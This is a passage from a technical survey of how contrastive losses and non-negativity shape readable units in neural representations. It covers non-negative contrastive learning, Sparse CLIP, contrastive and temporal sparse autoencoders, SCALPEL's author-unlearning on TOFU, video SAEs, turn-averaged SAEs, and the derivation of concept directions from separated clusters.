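The idea of making contrastive outputs non-negative is older than its use in SAEs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, added a ReLU to the end of an image network and asked when its coordinates would correspond to real groups in the data. Their theory uses a relative of InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss:

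$$\mathcal L=-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big].$$

The squared push is smallest when two codes are at a right angle, even when negative numbers are allowed. The ReLU therefore matters here mainly because it makes codes at right angles use separate coordinates.

This loss is a matrix factorisation in disguise, a result from 2021. Make a table with one row and one column for every possible altered image, and fill it with

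$$\bar A_{x,x'}=\frac{P(x,x')}{\sqrt{P(x)P(x')}},$$

where $P(x,x')$ is the probability that $x$ and $x'$ come up as a positive pair. Then look for a matrix $F$, with one row per image, such that $FF^\top$ is as close as possible to $\bar A$. If the row for $x$ is $\sqrt{P(x)}\,f(x)$, the squared error for one entry expands into three terms. One is a constant. The next is $-2P(x,x')\,f(x)\cdot f(x')$, which sums over the table to the pull. The last is $P(x)P(x')\,(f(x)\cdot f(x'))^2$, which sums to the push. Requiring $f$ to be non-negative turns the problem into non-negative matrix factorisation, a method known since the 1990s for splitting pictures of faces into recognisable parts.

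Rotating every row of $F$ leaves $FF^\top$ unchanged, so ordinary contrastive learning cannot determine the rotation. Non-negativity rules out some rotations, but not always all of them. If the only points are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), rotating both by 20 degrees keeps their coordinates positive. If the points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), any small rotation makes a coordinate negative. For non-negativity to rule out small rotations, the data must therefore include some points on the axes.

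Wang and colleagues express this as a condition on the data. They assume that every image belongs, with some probability, to one or more of $m$ hidden classes, and that the two members of a positive pair are independent draws from the same class. If the network has exactly $m$ outputs, and each class has at least one image that belongs to it alone, then the minimiser is unique up to the order of the coordinates:

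$$\phi_c(x)=\frac{P(c\mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}.$$

Each coordinate of $\phi$ is the probability of one hidden class, rescaled by how common the class is. The proof uses the right-angle argument again. Any other solution must be $\phi$ multiplied by a rotation or reflection matrix $T$. An image that belongs only to class $c$ has a code with one nonzero coordinate, so multiplying that code by $T$ gives a positive multiple of row $c$. Codes must be non-negative, so every row of $T$ must be too. The rows are also perpendicular, so no two can have nonzero entries in the same column. Since $T$ has $m$ rows and $m$ columns, each row has exactly one nonzero entry, and $T$ can only reorder the coordinates.

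An SAE has many more latents than this theorem allows. With spare coordinates, the solution is no longer unique, because a class could split its activity between two of them in fixed proportions, say 0.6 and 0.8. By the same argument about rows, each coordinate would still respond to only one class, so the latents would be redundant but not mixed.

The assumption about hidden classes is harder to satisfy, because two crops of one photograph are not independent draws from the class "dog". Wang and colleagues answer that the hidden classes may be much finer than the labels, and in the extreme each photograph could be its own class. In that case the assumption holds, but the theorem requires as many coordinates as there are photographs.

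They tested the method with SimCLR on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. About 90% of the coordinates were zero for any given image. Deleting most of the coordinates gave the clearest evidence that information had moved into particular ones. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on the projector's outputs.

| Coordinates kept | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% |
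| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| The 512 most active | 66.5% | 68.9% |

In the ordinary network, it hardly matters which coordinates are kept, as expected if the axes are arbitrary. In the non-negative network, a well-chosen quarter of the coordinates contains everything the classifier uses, but a random quarter contains only some of it.

Other results are more mixed. One score estimates how much information each coordinate carries that the others do not. It rose from 0.79 to 5.93 over the top ten coordinates, but only from 0.47 to 0.48 over all of them. The condition about single-class images was only roughly met on CIFAR-10, where even the images with the fewest active coordinates had two. Some coordinates were inactive on every image, 86 of 512 in one case. Letting a little gradient through for negative inputs helped on the CIFAR datasets, but a plain ReLU did better on ImageNet-100.

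### Features that many classes share

Hidden classes describe a photograph poorly when it contains several things. Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, give the example of a bird and an aeroplane, both against a blue sky. Suppose one coordinate stands for sky. Two crops of the bird photograph both contain sky, so the pull raises that coordinate. The aeroplane photograph is a negative, and its sky gives it a positive cosine with the bird photograph, so the push lowers the coordinate. They argue that these opposing effects keep common features from settling into clean coordinates. This is the same conflict between separation and shared material as before, but it occurs here without any reconstruction.

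They recorded each coordinate's gradients during training on CIFAR-100 to look for the conflict. In the non-negative network, coordinates that were active more often had more variable gradients, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.82. Coordinates with more variable gradients were less specific to one class. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a coordinate that is active on many images is bound to be less specific to one class, regardless of its gradients.

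Their remedy, BayesNCL, adds a small network that selects which coordinates to compare for each image. It predicts a probability for each coordinate, and those at 0.5 or below become zero. A penalty keeps the probabilities near a preset rate $\rho$.

The main measure, semantic consistency, is the share of images activating a coordinate that belong to the most common class among them, averaged over coordinates. It rose from 14.9% to 36.1% on ImageNet-100, from 9.9% to 22.0% on CIFAR-100, and from 53.8% to 56.5% on CIFAR-10. Linear accuracy on ImageNet-100 also rose slightly, from 69.6% to 70.4%. Keeping a fixed number of the largest coordinates, without a learned gate, gave a consistency of 14.3% on ImageNet-100, so sparsity alone does not explain the gain.

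The size of the gain depends on the settings. On CIFAR-100, increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised the ungated network's score from 9.9% to 20.0%, close to the gated network's 22.3%. Larger batches average out noisy gradients, so this result supports the diagnosis but makes the gate look less necessary. Cui and colleagues reply that such large batches need a lot of computing resources. The ImageNet-100 result also comes from the best of five widths. With 4,096 coordinates instead of 2,048, the gated network scored 24.9% and the ungated one 17.6%.

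The theory behind the gate is less convincing than the measurements. It predicts that a feature present in a share $\pi$ of images stays on only if

$$\gamma\,\pi(1-\pi)>\lambda\log(1/\rho),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The left side is indeed small for a background that appears in 99% of images. But it is equally small for a feature that appears in 1% of them, and on ImageNet-100 that describes a feature unique to one class, which is exactly what the method is supposed to keep. The proof also leaves out the penalty for closing a gate, which is $\log(1/(1-\rho))$. At the value used for ImageNet-100, $\rho=0.6$, the penalty is 0.92 for a closed gate and 0.51 for an open one, so this term actually favours open gates. Something else must be closing them, presumably the contrastive loss itself.

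What one wants to read from the code also matters. Semantic consistency uses object labels, so a coordinate that detected sky perfectly would score badly. The gated network's representations still retain information about backgrounds, since a linear classifier could identify backgrounds from them about as well as before (93.4% against 93.3%). But switching off common features is the wrong approach for someone looking for a sky latent.

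### Can the training objective alone give readable units?

If non-negativity and a contrastive loss are enough to align concepts with coordinates, a network trained this way might not need a separate SAE. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) tried this at a realistic scale, adding a ReLU after the final layer of each CLIP encoder and making the output much wider. The large model has 55,296 output coordinates, 72 times the usual 768, and was trained on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs.

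In smaller runs on 15 million pairs, adding a ReLU at the normal width reduced accuracy, and widening the output without a ReLU brought no benefit. With both changes, accuracy rose as the output grew. The ReLU worked much better than an explicit sparsity penalty or a rule that kept only the 512 largest coordinates. Those methods made the codes sparse from the start of training, while with a ReLU the sparsity developed gradually.

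Limits that kept CLIP's learned temperature higher made the codes sparser, with fewer active coordinates. Qin and colleagues do not fully explain this, but the gradient of InfoNCE suggests a possible reason. At a higher temperature, training also pushes the anchor away from negatives that overlap with it only slightly, which can remove small shared activations that would remain at a low temperature.

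The table compares two sparse models with a dense one trained on the same data. The retrieval column gives the share of captions for which the model ranked the right image first.

| Model | Active coordinates | Average of six classification tests | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 75.1% | 78.0% | 45.5% |
| Sparse, lowest τ = 0.02 | 0.66% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 43.7% |
| Sparse, lowest τ = 0.025 | 0.47% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 41.8% |

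Classification got only slightly worse, but retrieval declined as the codes got sparser. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse codes mostly represent the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several subjects. The wider output layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and they don't establish how much of the performance comes from this increase.

The readability of each coordinate was measured by how similar the images that activate it are, according to a separate CLIP model. The average similarity on ImageNet was 0.559 for the sparser model and about 0.52 for two publicly available SAEs trained on CLIP. Random pairs of images score 0.485, so the sparser model's margin over chance was roughly double that of the SAEs. This is encouraging, but the SAEs came from other projects and were trained on other CLIP models. A fairer test would train an SAE on the dense model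 in the table.

Individual coordinates also changed meaning during training. One responded to goatee beards, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another ended up responding to the word "conjunctivitis" and to pictures of eye make-up. The objective produced many coordinates with an obvious label but did not guarantee that each stood for a single thing.

*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses forward-forward training, without a sparsity penalty or reconstruction. Each layer learns from its own loss, and no gradient passes between layers. The input is the sum of two CLIP image representations. Each layer learns to give a high average squared activation if the two images come from the same broad category, and a low one if they don't.

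The network also has a separate group of neurons for each category, about 300 groups for ImageNet, and the labels determine which group processes an anchor. The groups are small three-layer networks that share no weights. Separate categories therefore have separate coordinates by design, so this separation doesn't have to be learned through the contrastive loss, though structure within a category could be.

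To judge the neurons, Tang and colleagues collected the 20 images that activated each one most strongly and kept the neurons whose images were most alike. GPT-5.4-mini captioned the images and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each neuron. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash then each judged whether the explanation fitted each image. Across 430 neurons, the explanations fitted 82.9% of the images according to one model and 82.4% according to the other.

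These scores are hard to interpret. The neurons had already passed a test for similar images, and the explanations came from the same images that the models then scored. The evaluation did not compare the neurons with SAE latents, CLIP's own neurons, or a version of the network without the reserved groups. It also did not include images that activated a neuron weakly, so it could not show whether a "water in the background" neuron stays inactive when there is no water, which is half of what latent selectivity requires.

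Tang and colleagues also report that deeper layers respond to more abstract things: eggnog in the first layer, objects that fasten or link in the second, and water in the background in the third. They base this on selected examples and did not measure abstraction. When used to train a classifier from scratch, the method reached 75.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.9% for the best earlier forward-forward method they list and 87.9% for ordinary training.

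## What happens when a contrastive loss is added to a sparse autoencoder?

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps whatever helps it rebuild activations from a few latents. Several research teams have added a contrastive loss because they suspect that some concepts contribute too little to the activations for reconstruction to pick them out. The added loss moves the codes for different groups of inputs apart. The design affects whether single latents also become more selective and how much reconstruction worsens.

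### Why reconstruction favours the background

Zehavi and colleagues, whose method SCALPEL suppresses a language model's knowledge of particular authors, explain the problem with a short calculation. Suppose an activation is a sum of components, one per concept: $h=\sum_j m_j$. The energy of concept $j$ is the average squared length of its component, $E_j=\mathbb E\|m_j\|^2$. Let $C_j$ be the share of this energy that the SAE captures, so that the average squared error on that component is $E_j(1-C_j)$. If the errors on different concepts are uncorrelated, the cross terms average to zero when we expand the total squared error, which leaves

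$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j).$$

Capturing a little more of concept $j$ therefore lowers the loss by $E_j\,\Delta C_j$. If the background (grammar, format, common vocabulary) has 300 times the energy of the facts about one author, capturing an extra 1% of the background lowers the loss three times as much as capturing those facts perfectly. The model itself may still depend heavily on the author's component. Zehavi and colleagues present this as an account of incentives and don't claim that a trained SAE has to miss low-energy concepts.

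They also measured a gap of this kind in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. In activations on background text, the three directions with the most variance had a combined variance of 3,787,695. After they removed those directions from the activations on texts about the target authors, the three strongest remaining directions had a combined variance of 11,517, about 329 times smaller. They point out that this ratio compares the background with what remains of the target after the removal, so it doesn't show that the target as a whole has 329 times less variance.

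There are two more reasons not to rely on the number. First, removing the strongest directions shrinks almost any set of activations. Zehavi and colleagues say the gap is far larger than for a random split of the same data, but they give no figure for that control. Second, the variances must come from raw activations, while their SAEs work on standardised ones, where every dimension has variance 1 and the total would be 1,536, the number of dimensions in this model. The incentive during SAE training could therefore be much less lopsided.

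### What each design pulls and pushes

Contrastive SAEs keep the reconstruction error and add a term that compares codes. They differ mainly in which pairs they compare. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) pairs each token with the one before it, because the subject of a text usually changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) applies this idea to video, where a positive pair can be the same image patch in consecutive frames. *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang et al., 2025) introduces Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), which compresses embeddings to make searches faster.

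| Design | Positives | Negatives | Latents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | The previous token | Tokens from other pairs in the batch | 20% of them |
| SCALPEL | Tokens from texts about the same author | Tokens from background text | A separate block |
| Video SAE (temporal version) | The same patch in the next frame | Other patches in the batch | All |
| CSR | The example itself, or examples of the same class | The rest of the batch | All |

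The last column matters because latents that two tokens share can dominate the similarity between their codes. Suppose two tokens both activate a "grammar" latent at 3, and each also activates a latent of its own at 1. Their codes, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), have cosine similarity 0.9. To lower it, training has to weaken the grammar latent, which reconstruction needs. If the contrastive loss is applied only to the last two coordinates, the cosine similarity is already 0 and the two losses don't conflict.

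SCALPEL uses this kind of split: one encoder produces a common block of latents, another produces a target-specific block, and the decoder takes both as input. Zehavi and colleagues took the idea from a contrastive SAE that Yoann Poupart built in 2024 to interpret how chess-playing agents plan.

CSR is the odd one out. Its printed loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i)}{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j)},$$

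so each code is its own positive, and nothing pulls two different examples together. If the codes had unit length, $z_i\cdot z_i$ would always be 1 and only the push would remain. The formula doesn't normalise them, though, so $z_i\cdot z_i$ is the squared length of the code and the loss also rewards longer codes. An appendix adds that for text classification and clustering, Wen and colleagues used examples of the same class as positives. That version does have a pull, and it needs labels.

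On ImageNet, with 32 active latents, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 68.9% for a plain SAE and 70.2% for CSR. Linear classifier accuracy barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.4%. The contrastive loss therefore seems to have improved the distances between codes without making the classes easier to separate linearly. On text, average accuracy across three classification datasets rose more, from 83.6% to 86.5%, but there CSR was trained with class labels and the plain SAE was not.

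Wen and colleagues also report fewer dead latents (latents that never activate) when only a few can be active at once. They attribute this to the uniqueness theorem for non-negative contrastive learning. But when every image is its own positive, the theorem applies only if there is one latent per training image. ImageNet would require 1.28 million latents, and CSR has 8,192. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect each CSR latent to represent one concept. Wen and colleagues tested CSR on search and classification but did not examine what individual latents respond to.

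### Pairing neighbouring tokens

The Temporal SAE puts 20% of its latents in a "high-level" group. It is trained to reconstruct the activation from this group alone and also from the full set of latents. The contrastive term uses only the high-level latents. This term is lower when each token's code is more similar to the code of the previous token than to the previous-token codes of the other pairs in the batch. The same comparison is also made with the roles of the current and previous tokens swapped.

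The formula has no temperature, which amounts to setting τ=1. With non-negative codes, a positive pair can then have at most $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of a negative pair. With $N$ pairs, the loss in each direction is $\log N$ if every token has the same code and $\log(1+(N-1)/e)$ at best, a difference of only about 1. The loss therefore exerts weak pressure, spread over the whole batch. Bhalla and colleagues note that the usual softmax may not suit non-negative codes. They suggest subtracting the average similarity of the positive pairs from that of all pairs, but leave this to future work.

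The SAE has about 16,000 latents, of which 20 are active on an average token, and was trained on two small language models, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. The closest comparison is a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same two groups and the same nested reconstruction but no contrastive term. Smoothness was measured for each latent that fired in a text as its largest change between neighbouring tokens divided by the change in the model's own activation, so lower values are smoother.

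| Model and SAE | Variance explained | High-level latents | Other latents | All latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Temporal | 94% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 95% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Gemma, Temporal | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 75% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The contrastive term sorted the latents, so that slowly changing ones ended up in the high-level group and quickly changing ones in the other. It made reconstruction only slightly worse and the code as a whole only slightly smoother.

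To find out what the latents encode, Bhalla and colleagues fitted probes to the codes of exam questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. The probes used either the whole code or only 1 to 20 latents to predict a question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAE clearly beat the ordinary SAEs on subject and question, and was only slightly worse, if at all, on part of speech. The pattern held on Wikipedia and other web text. The subject result is more informative than the question result, because the loss trains almost directly for identifying the question but never pairs two different questions about the same subject.

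Other measures of individual latents didn't improve. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would fire. On Pythia, the Temporal SAE scored 0.81 and the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.83. On Gemma, both scored 0.83. Absorption, where a specialised latent fires in place of a broader one on some inputs, was about as common with the contrastive loss as without it (0.24 against 0.22).

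Steering did improve with the Temporal SAE. Bhalla and colleagues raised 30 latents one at a time in Gemma-2-2B, at a range of strengths, and used Llama-3.3-70B to grade whether each output contained the concept and whether it was coherent. The Temporal SAE gave a better trade-off between the two than either Matryoshka SAE they tried. In one example, at the highest strength, its latent for medical case reports still produced a readable case report, while the Matryoshka latent produced a string of repeated digits. This makes sense, since steering holds a latent on over a whole passage, and these latents had already been trained to stay on. However, the grader judged each output against that latent's own description, and one of the comparison SAEs had much narrower descriptions, which are harder to match. The test also didn't measure effects on unrelated concepts, which are the other half of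 causal specificity.

Latents that stay on across a passage are also convenient for comparing whole texts. In a dataset of human preferences about chatbot safety, the Temporal SAE's latents for crime and violence were more active on the responses that people had rejected. Its latents for "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases" were also more active on those responses, but these two tracked length, and the rejected responses were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38 for the preferred ones.

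### Removing the push

Bhalla and colleagues tested on Pythia whether the loss needs to push codes apart or whether it is enough to make the codes of neighbouring tokens similar. They replaced the contrastive term with the penalty $\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|^2$, which only pulls neighbouring codes together. The table shows the change relative to the normal Temporal SAE for this variation and two others. The probes used five latents.

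| Variation | Subject | Which question | Part of speech | Smoothness score (high-level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull only | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Positive drawn from further back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Half the latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

Without the push, the code lost information about subject and question, while the variance explained rose by 0.01. More surprisingly, a penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens made the high-level latents less smooth. Their score (last column) rose from 0.09 to about 0.16, which is worse than the 0.12 of a Matryoshka SAE with no temporal term. This may be because the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to keep these latents off most of the time. The smoothness score counts only latents that fire somewhere in the text, so latents that fire rarely but sharply would score badly.

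This is good evidence that the contrastive term does more than smooth the code, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the push. The replacement also switched from cosine similarity to squared distance, which depends on the size of the codes, and its weight may have been poorly chosen. Keeping cosine similarity and removing only the negatives would have tested the push alone.

The pairing rule strongly affects what the code captures, as the second row shows. When the positive example could be up to about 25 tokens back, the code gained a lot of information about which passage a token came from and lost a similar amount of information about grammar.

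### Separating one author from everything else

SCALPEL has a narrower target than a Temporal SAE. Zehavi and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors. They fine-tuned a model on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. The same process generated all the authors, and the split between those to forget and those to keep is random, so the two groups share style, format and vocabulary, and their activations overlap heavily.

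For each author to be forgotten, another language model rewrote the material using 16 templates, including biographies, encyclopedia-style passages and multi-step questions. The researchers also translated the texts into French, Spanish or German and back. The wording changes but the names, dates and titles stay the same, which should encourage the code to represent the facts.

They scored each latent $q$ for an author $a$ by

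$$s_q(a)=\frac{\mu_q(a)}{\mu_q(\text{bg})+\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_q$ is the latent's average activation, multiplied by the length of its decoder vector, on text about the author or on background text (bg), and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The next table puts this score, averaged over each author's five best latents, beside the separation gap, which is the mean cosine within an author minus the mean cosine between author and background. Both come from Qwen. The last three columns give the best forgetting margin during tuning, defined as the model's average probability of the right answer on material it should keep minus the same probability on material it should forget.

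| SAE | Separation gap | Top-5 selectivity | Margin, Qwen | Margin, Llama | Margin, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.01 | 1.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Contrastive, one code | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive, split code | 0.43 | 24.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

In the plain SAE, two tokens about the same author were no more alike than a token about the author and a token of background text. Adding the contrastive loss changed that and made the SAE's best latents about twice as selective. Splitting the code, so that the loss acted on a block that didn't have to carry the shared material, then raised selectivity another sixfold, so most of the gain came from the architecture.

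But the extra selectivity made no difference to the margin. One explanation is that the score is a ratio of averages, which can be large just because the denominator is tiny. A latent that fires on one in a thousand of an author's tokens and nowhere else would score very well but be of little use for forgetting. A score of 4 may also have been enough for this benchmark already.

To make the model forget, SCALPEL subtracts the selected latents' contributions from the activation:

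$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\sum_{q\in S}z_q(h)\,d_q,$$

leaving out the rescaling from standardised to ordinary activations. The set $S$ is the same for every input, and nobody has to tell the system which author a question concerns, since a latent that is off subtracts nothing. Replacing $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction would have been simpler, but the reconstruction error damaged the model even before they removed anything.

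Selectivity does limit the side effects on average. If every selected latent has a score of at least $s_{\min}$, its average activation on the background is at most $1/s_{\min}$ times its average on the author. Adding up the lengths of the subtracted vectors gives

$$\mathbb E_{\text{bg}}\|h-\tilde h\|\le\frac{\alpha}{s_{\min}}\sum_{q\in S}\mu_q(a).$$

With a threshold of 10, the average change to background activations is at most $\alpha/10$ times the selected latents' total activation on the author's text. Individual background tokens may change much more, and a small change in a sensitive direction can still alter the model's behaviour. The bound does not hold if no latent reaches the threshold, because SCALPEL then selects the best one anyway.

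In the final tests, with five full runs per model, plain SAEs lost general ability as forgetting increased, while contrastive SAEs kept much more of it. SCALPEL was competitive with Gradient Difference and RMU, two methods that change the model's weights. Zehavi and colleagues also tested 50 author-latent pairs one at a time. Latents with higher scores generally gave better trade-offs between forgetting and retaining. The exceptions may occur because the score ignores which way the decoder vector points.

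These results are the strongest evidence so far that a contrastive loss can give an SAE latents that are useful for a narrow intervention, but they come from one synthetic benchmark and three models of roughly one to two billion parameters. The contrastive SAEs were also trained with the author labels, while the plain SAE was trained without them. The study doesn't include a fairer baseline, such as a difference-of-means direction fitted to the same labels. SCALPEL also only filters activations at one layer, so the information is still in the weights if someone turns the filter off.

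### Video, where the cost is visible

Reconstruction quality fell negligibly for text but substantially for video. Dokme and Vishwanath trained SAEs with 6,144 latents, 64 of them active per patch, on the outputs of DINOv2, a network trained on still images. The video clips came from Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of hands performing 174 kinds of action on objects.

A plain SAE encodes each patch separately and keeps the 64 largest latents, so a slight change between frames can replace one latent with another. A latent for a hand may fire in one frame, vanish in the next and come back later. Dokme and Vishwanath measured this instability by correlating each latent's activation with its activation one frame later.

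| Representation | Variance explained | Correlation between frames | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw DINOv2 | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Plain SAE | 45.4% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Temporal contrastive | 32.0% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Temporal contrastive, two groups | 33.4% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 28.1% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

Raising the weight of the contrastive term makes the latents steadier but the reconstruction worse, and Dokme and Vishwanath treat the weight as a setting for users to choose. The best classification result, 21.3%, came from a version with a high contrastive weight that also pairs neighbouring patches within a frame. This was 3.9 points above the raw features. The plain SAE improved on the raw features by 1.7 points, so the contrastive loss added the other 2.2.

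This gain did not generalise consistently to other datasets, networks, layers and tasks. On Kinetics-400, which has more camera movement, the raw features reached 33.3% accuracy, the plain SAE 28.3% and the contrastive SAE 30.5%, so the contrastive loss recovered only part of what the SAE had lost. When the camera moves, the same patch shows different things in consecutive frames, so the positive pairs are often wrong. With VideoMAE, a network trained on video, the contrastive loss made almost no difference. At a middle layer of DINOv2, it reduced accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%. In a search for clips by written description, the raw features ranked a correct clip first for 4.6% of descriptions, the plain SAE for 13.0% and the contrastive SAE for 13.1%, so nearly all the improvement came from the plain SAE.

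Dokme and Vishwanath also looked at how the information was distributed over latents. They fitted a linear classifier to the codes, zeroed the ten latents with the largest weights, and tested the same classifier again. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points with the temporal contrastive SAE, from 20.2% to 10.9%, and by one point with the plain SAE. Zeroing ten random latents did not reduce accuracy for either SAE. The contrastive loss apparently concentrated the useful information in a few latents.

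I would be careful with that reading for three reasons. Zeroing the top 100 latents, which left 16.1%, did less damage than zeroing the top ten, so the large drop partly reflects how positive and negative weights cancel in this classifier. The most accurate version lost only 1.7 points when its top ten latents were zeroed, so concentration is not a general effect of contrastive training. Finally, the intervention changed the inputs of a probe and not the video network, so it can't establish causal specificity.

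The evidence about single latents is weaker. For each of 50 leading latents, Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips that activated it most and counted how many showed the most common action among them. The average was 1.36 for the plain SAE, 1.60 for the temporal version and 1.74 for the best version. The contrastive loss helped, but the average stayed below two clips in eight. They also computed a monosemanticity score, but it has a flaw that a later section explains. In a control experiment, an SAE with a random, frozen decoder classified actions about as well as one with a learned decoder (19.6% against 19.7%) but reconstructed far worse, so good class separability evidently doesn't require a meaningful dictionary.

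### Concepts that appear at scattered tokens

Pairing neighbouring tokens assumes that meaningful features change slowly. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) object in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that conceptual latents in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions. For example, a latent for sarcasm might fire on four words in a long reply. Pulling the codes of neighbouring tokens together would then either blur the latent or keep it out of the high-level group.

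Their alternative is to average the model's activations over a whole conversation turn and train an ordinary SAE on the averages, without a contrastive loss. The energy argument suggests why this might work. Suppose a concept appears at $k$ of the $L$ tokens in a turn, and each token also has its own independent detail. Averaging multiplies the detail's energy by $1/L$. The concept's average energy per token was proportional to $k/L$, and after averaging it is proportional to $(k/L)^2$. The concept therefore gains a factor of $k$ relative to the detail, whether or not the $k$ tokens are adjacent.

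Der and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a large set of chatbot conversations. In one of their examples, the model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The turn-averaged SAE's active latents included ones for wrong answers to digit puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's were only for digits and arithmetic. The researchers picked such examples by hand, so their systematic comparison is more useful. In that comparison, a language model read descriptions of the active latents and either picked the matching text out of ten or judged which of two lists described the text more completely.

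| SAE | Right text out of ten | Comparisons won on completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Per token, strongest activation | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per token, summed activation | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |

So the latents that described a text best were worse at identifying it. A text is easiest to recognise by an unusual word, and averaging removes that kind of detail. Part of the advantage in completeness may come from how the descriptions were written, because the model that wrote them was given whole turns for one SAE and highlighted tokens for the other. Turn-averaged latents also can't replace ordinary ones. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had an error 1.8 times the energy of the activations, which is worse than outputting zero.

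Der and colleagues did not test a Temporal SAE. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, did, using Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the same billion tokens of training text for every method. Their SAEs read the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs that average. The Cross-Chunk version has to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, $\mu_B$, from its own, $\mu_A$:

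$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\|\hat y(\mu_A)-\mu_B\|^2+\|\hat y(\mu_B)-\mu_A\|^2\big].$$

The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the second can't affect the first chunk's activations. Like a contrastive loss, this objective rewards information shared by the two chunks. It needs no negatives because the targets come from a frozen model and stay fixed during training. A constant output would leave an error equal to the full variance of the targets, so the loss discourages collapse.

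One test used SAE codes to match passages from the same document that shared few words. The right passage was among the top five in 77.0% of cases for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best of the token-level methods. Another test was detecting backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, with giveaway words such as "wait" removed. Mean-Chunk found 66% of the cases, while the Temporal SAE and an ordinary SAE each found under 5%.

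These differences are large, but the first task closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, and both tasks concern passages, which favours methods that encode passages. Wang and colleagues also examined 1,000 random latents from each dictionary and counted those whose strongest contexts shared a meaning that no surface pattern could explain. The share was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for the ordinary SAE. Mean-Chunk has no contrastive term and does not predict a neighbour, so encoding longer stretches of text was enough to double the share.

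## Does a separated cluster give a direction that identifies the concept?

Suppose contrastive training has moved the activations for a concept into a cluster well away from everything else. To find the concept in a new activation, or add it to one, a researcher still has to turn the cluster into a vector. The several standard methods for doing this give the same direction when the classes have collapsed to points, but can give very different directions otherwise.

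### Four candidate directions

Let $\mu_1$ be the mean activation on inputs with the concept, $\mu_0$ the mean on inputs without it, and $\Delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$. Let $S$ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how activations vary around the mean of their own class. The candidates are:

- The difference of class means, $w_{\text{DM}}=\Delta$.
- Fisher's direction, $w_{\text{F}}=S^{-1}\Delta$, which gives less weight to directions in which each class varies a lot.
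- The weights of a logistic probe, which minimise $\frac1N\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\|w\|^2$, where $y_i$ is 1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the others, and $\lambda$ penalises large weights.
- The decoder vector $d_q$ of an SAE latent. Labels play no part in training it, although somebody usually needs them to choose $q$.

A natural way to score a direction as a detector is to project both classes onto it and count how many standard deviations separate their means:

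$$D(w)=\frac{|w\cdot\Delta|}{\sqrt{w^\top S\,w}}.$$

Fisher's direction gives the largest possible value, $\sqrt{\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta}$.

On a collapsed simplex, the first three candidates give the same direction. The class centres $v_1,\dots,v_K$ sum to zero, so the mean of all classes other than $k$ is $-v_k/(K-1)$. Subtracting it from $v_k$ gives $\tfrac{K}{K-1}v_k$, so the difference of means points along $v_k$. Fisher's formula can't be used directly because $S$ is zero and has no inverse. The usual fix is to add $\epsilon I$ to $S$, which gives $(\epsilon I)^{-1}\Delta=\Delta/\epsilon$, the same direction as the difference of means.

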